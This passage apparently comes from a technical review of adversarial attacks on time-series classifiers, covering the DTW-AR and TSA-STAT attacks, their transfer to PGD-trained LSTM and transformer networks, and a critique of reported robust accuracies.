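There are more measurements for time warping. The DTW-AR attack of Belkhouja and colleagues picks a random alignment between the original and altered series and keeps the total distance along it small. This also keeps the DTW distance small, since it cannot exceed that total. Another term in the loss increases the Euclidean distance between the two series, to reach examples that norm-limited training is unlikely to have covered.

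The table shows how often DTW-AR examples made against one network also produced the attacker's chosen label in another.

| Dataset | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, PGD-trained | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 89% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 98% | 91% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 65% | 55% | 91% | 85% |
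| RacketSports | 91% | 85% | 73% | 66% |

PGD training lowered the attacks' success rate in nine of the ten cases, by an average of 8 percentage points for the LSTM and 7 for the transformer, a network that weighs all time steps against each other. This is little protection, and attacks directly against the PGD-trained networks would probably succeed more often. The first row is of limited use because the ordinary networks correctly classified only 26% and 22% of the clean AtrialFibrillation series.

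TSA-STAT also succeeded against PGD-trained networks. Belkhouja and Doppa tested it on two motion-sensor datasets, against networks that included PGD-trained ones, and report success rates of at least 70% in most tests. They also found that networks trained on TSA-STAT examples resisted the learned attack of Karim and colleagues.

Belkhouja and colleagues tested networks trained on DTW-AR examples against PGD and reported high accuracy on almost every dataset. But they used only PGD examples that had already fooled the undefended network. A new PGD attack on the retrained network might find other examples that fool it.

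The accuracies on DTW-AR examples are also too high to be robust accuracies. On Heartbeat, the retrained network scored 75% on clean series and 96% on altered ones. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same series, so either the test left out some of the difficult series or the network had learned to recognise the alterations.

Networks did worst when every DTW-AR training example came from an attack that increased its Euclidean distance from the original, because too few training examples were then close to the original. Including both close and distant examples gave a better defence. For a sensor with both bounded errors and timing faults, training on both kinds of error may therefore be better than replacing the L-infinity limit with a time-warping distance.
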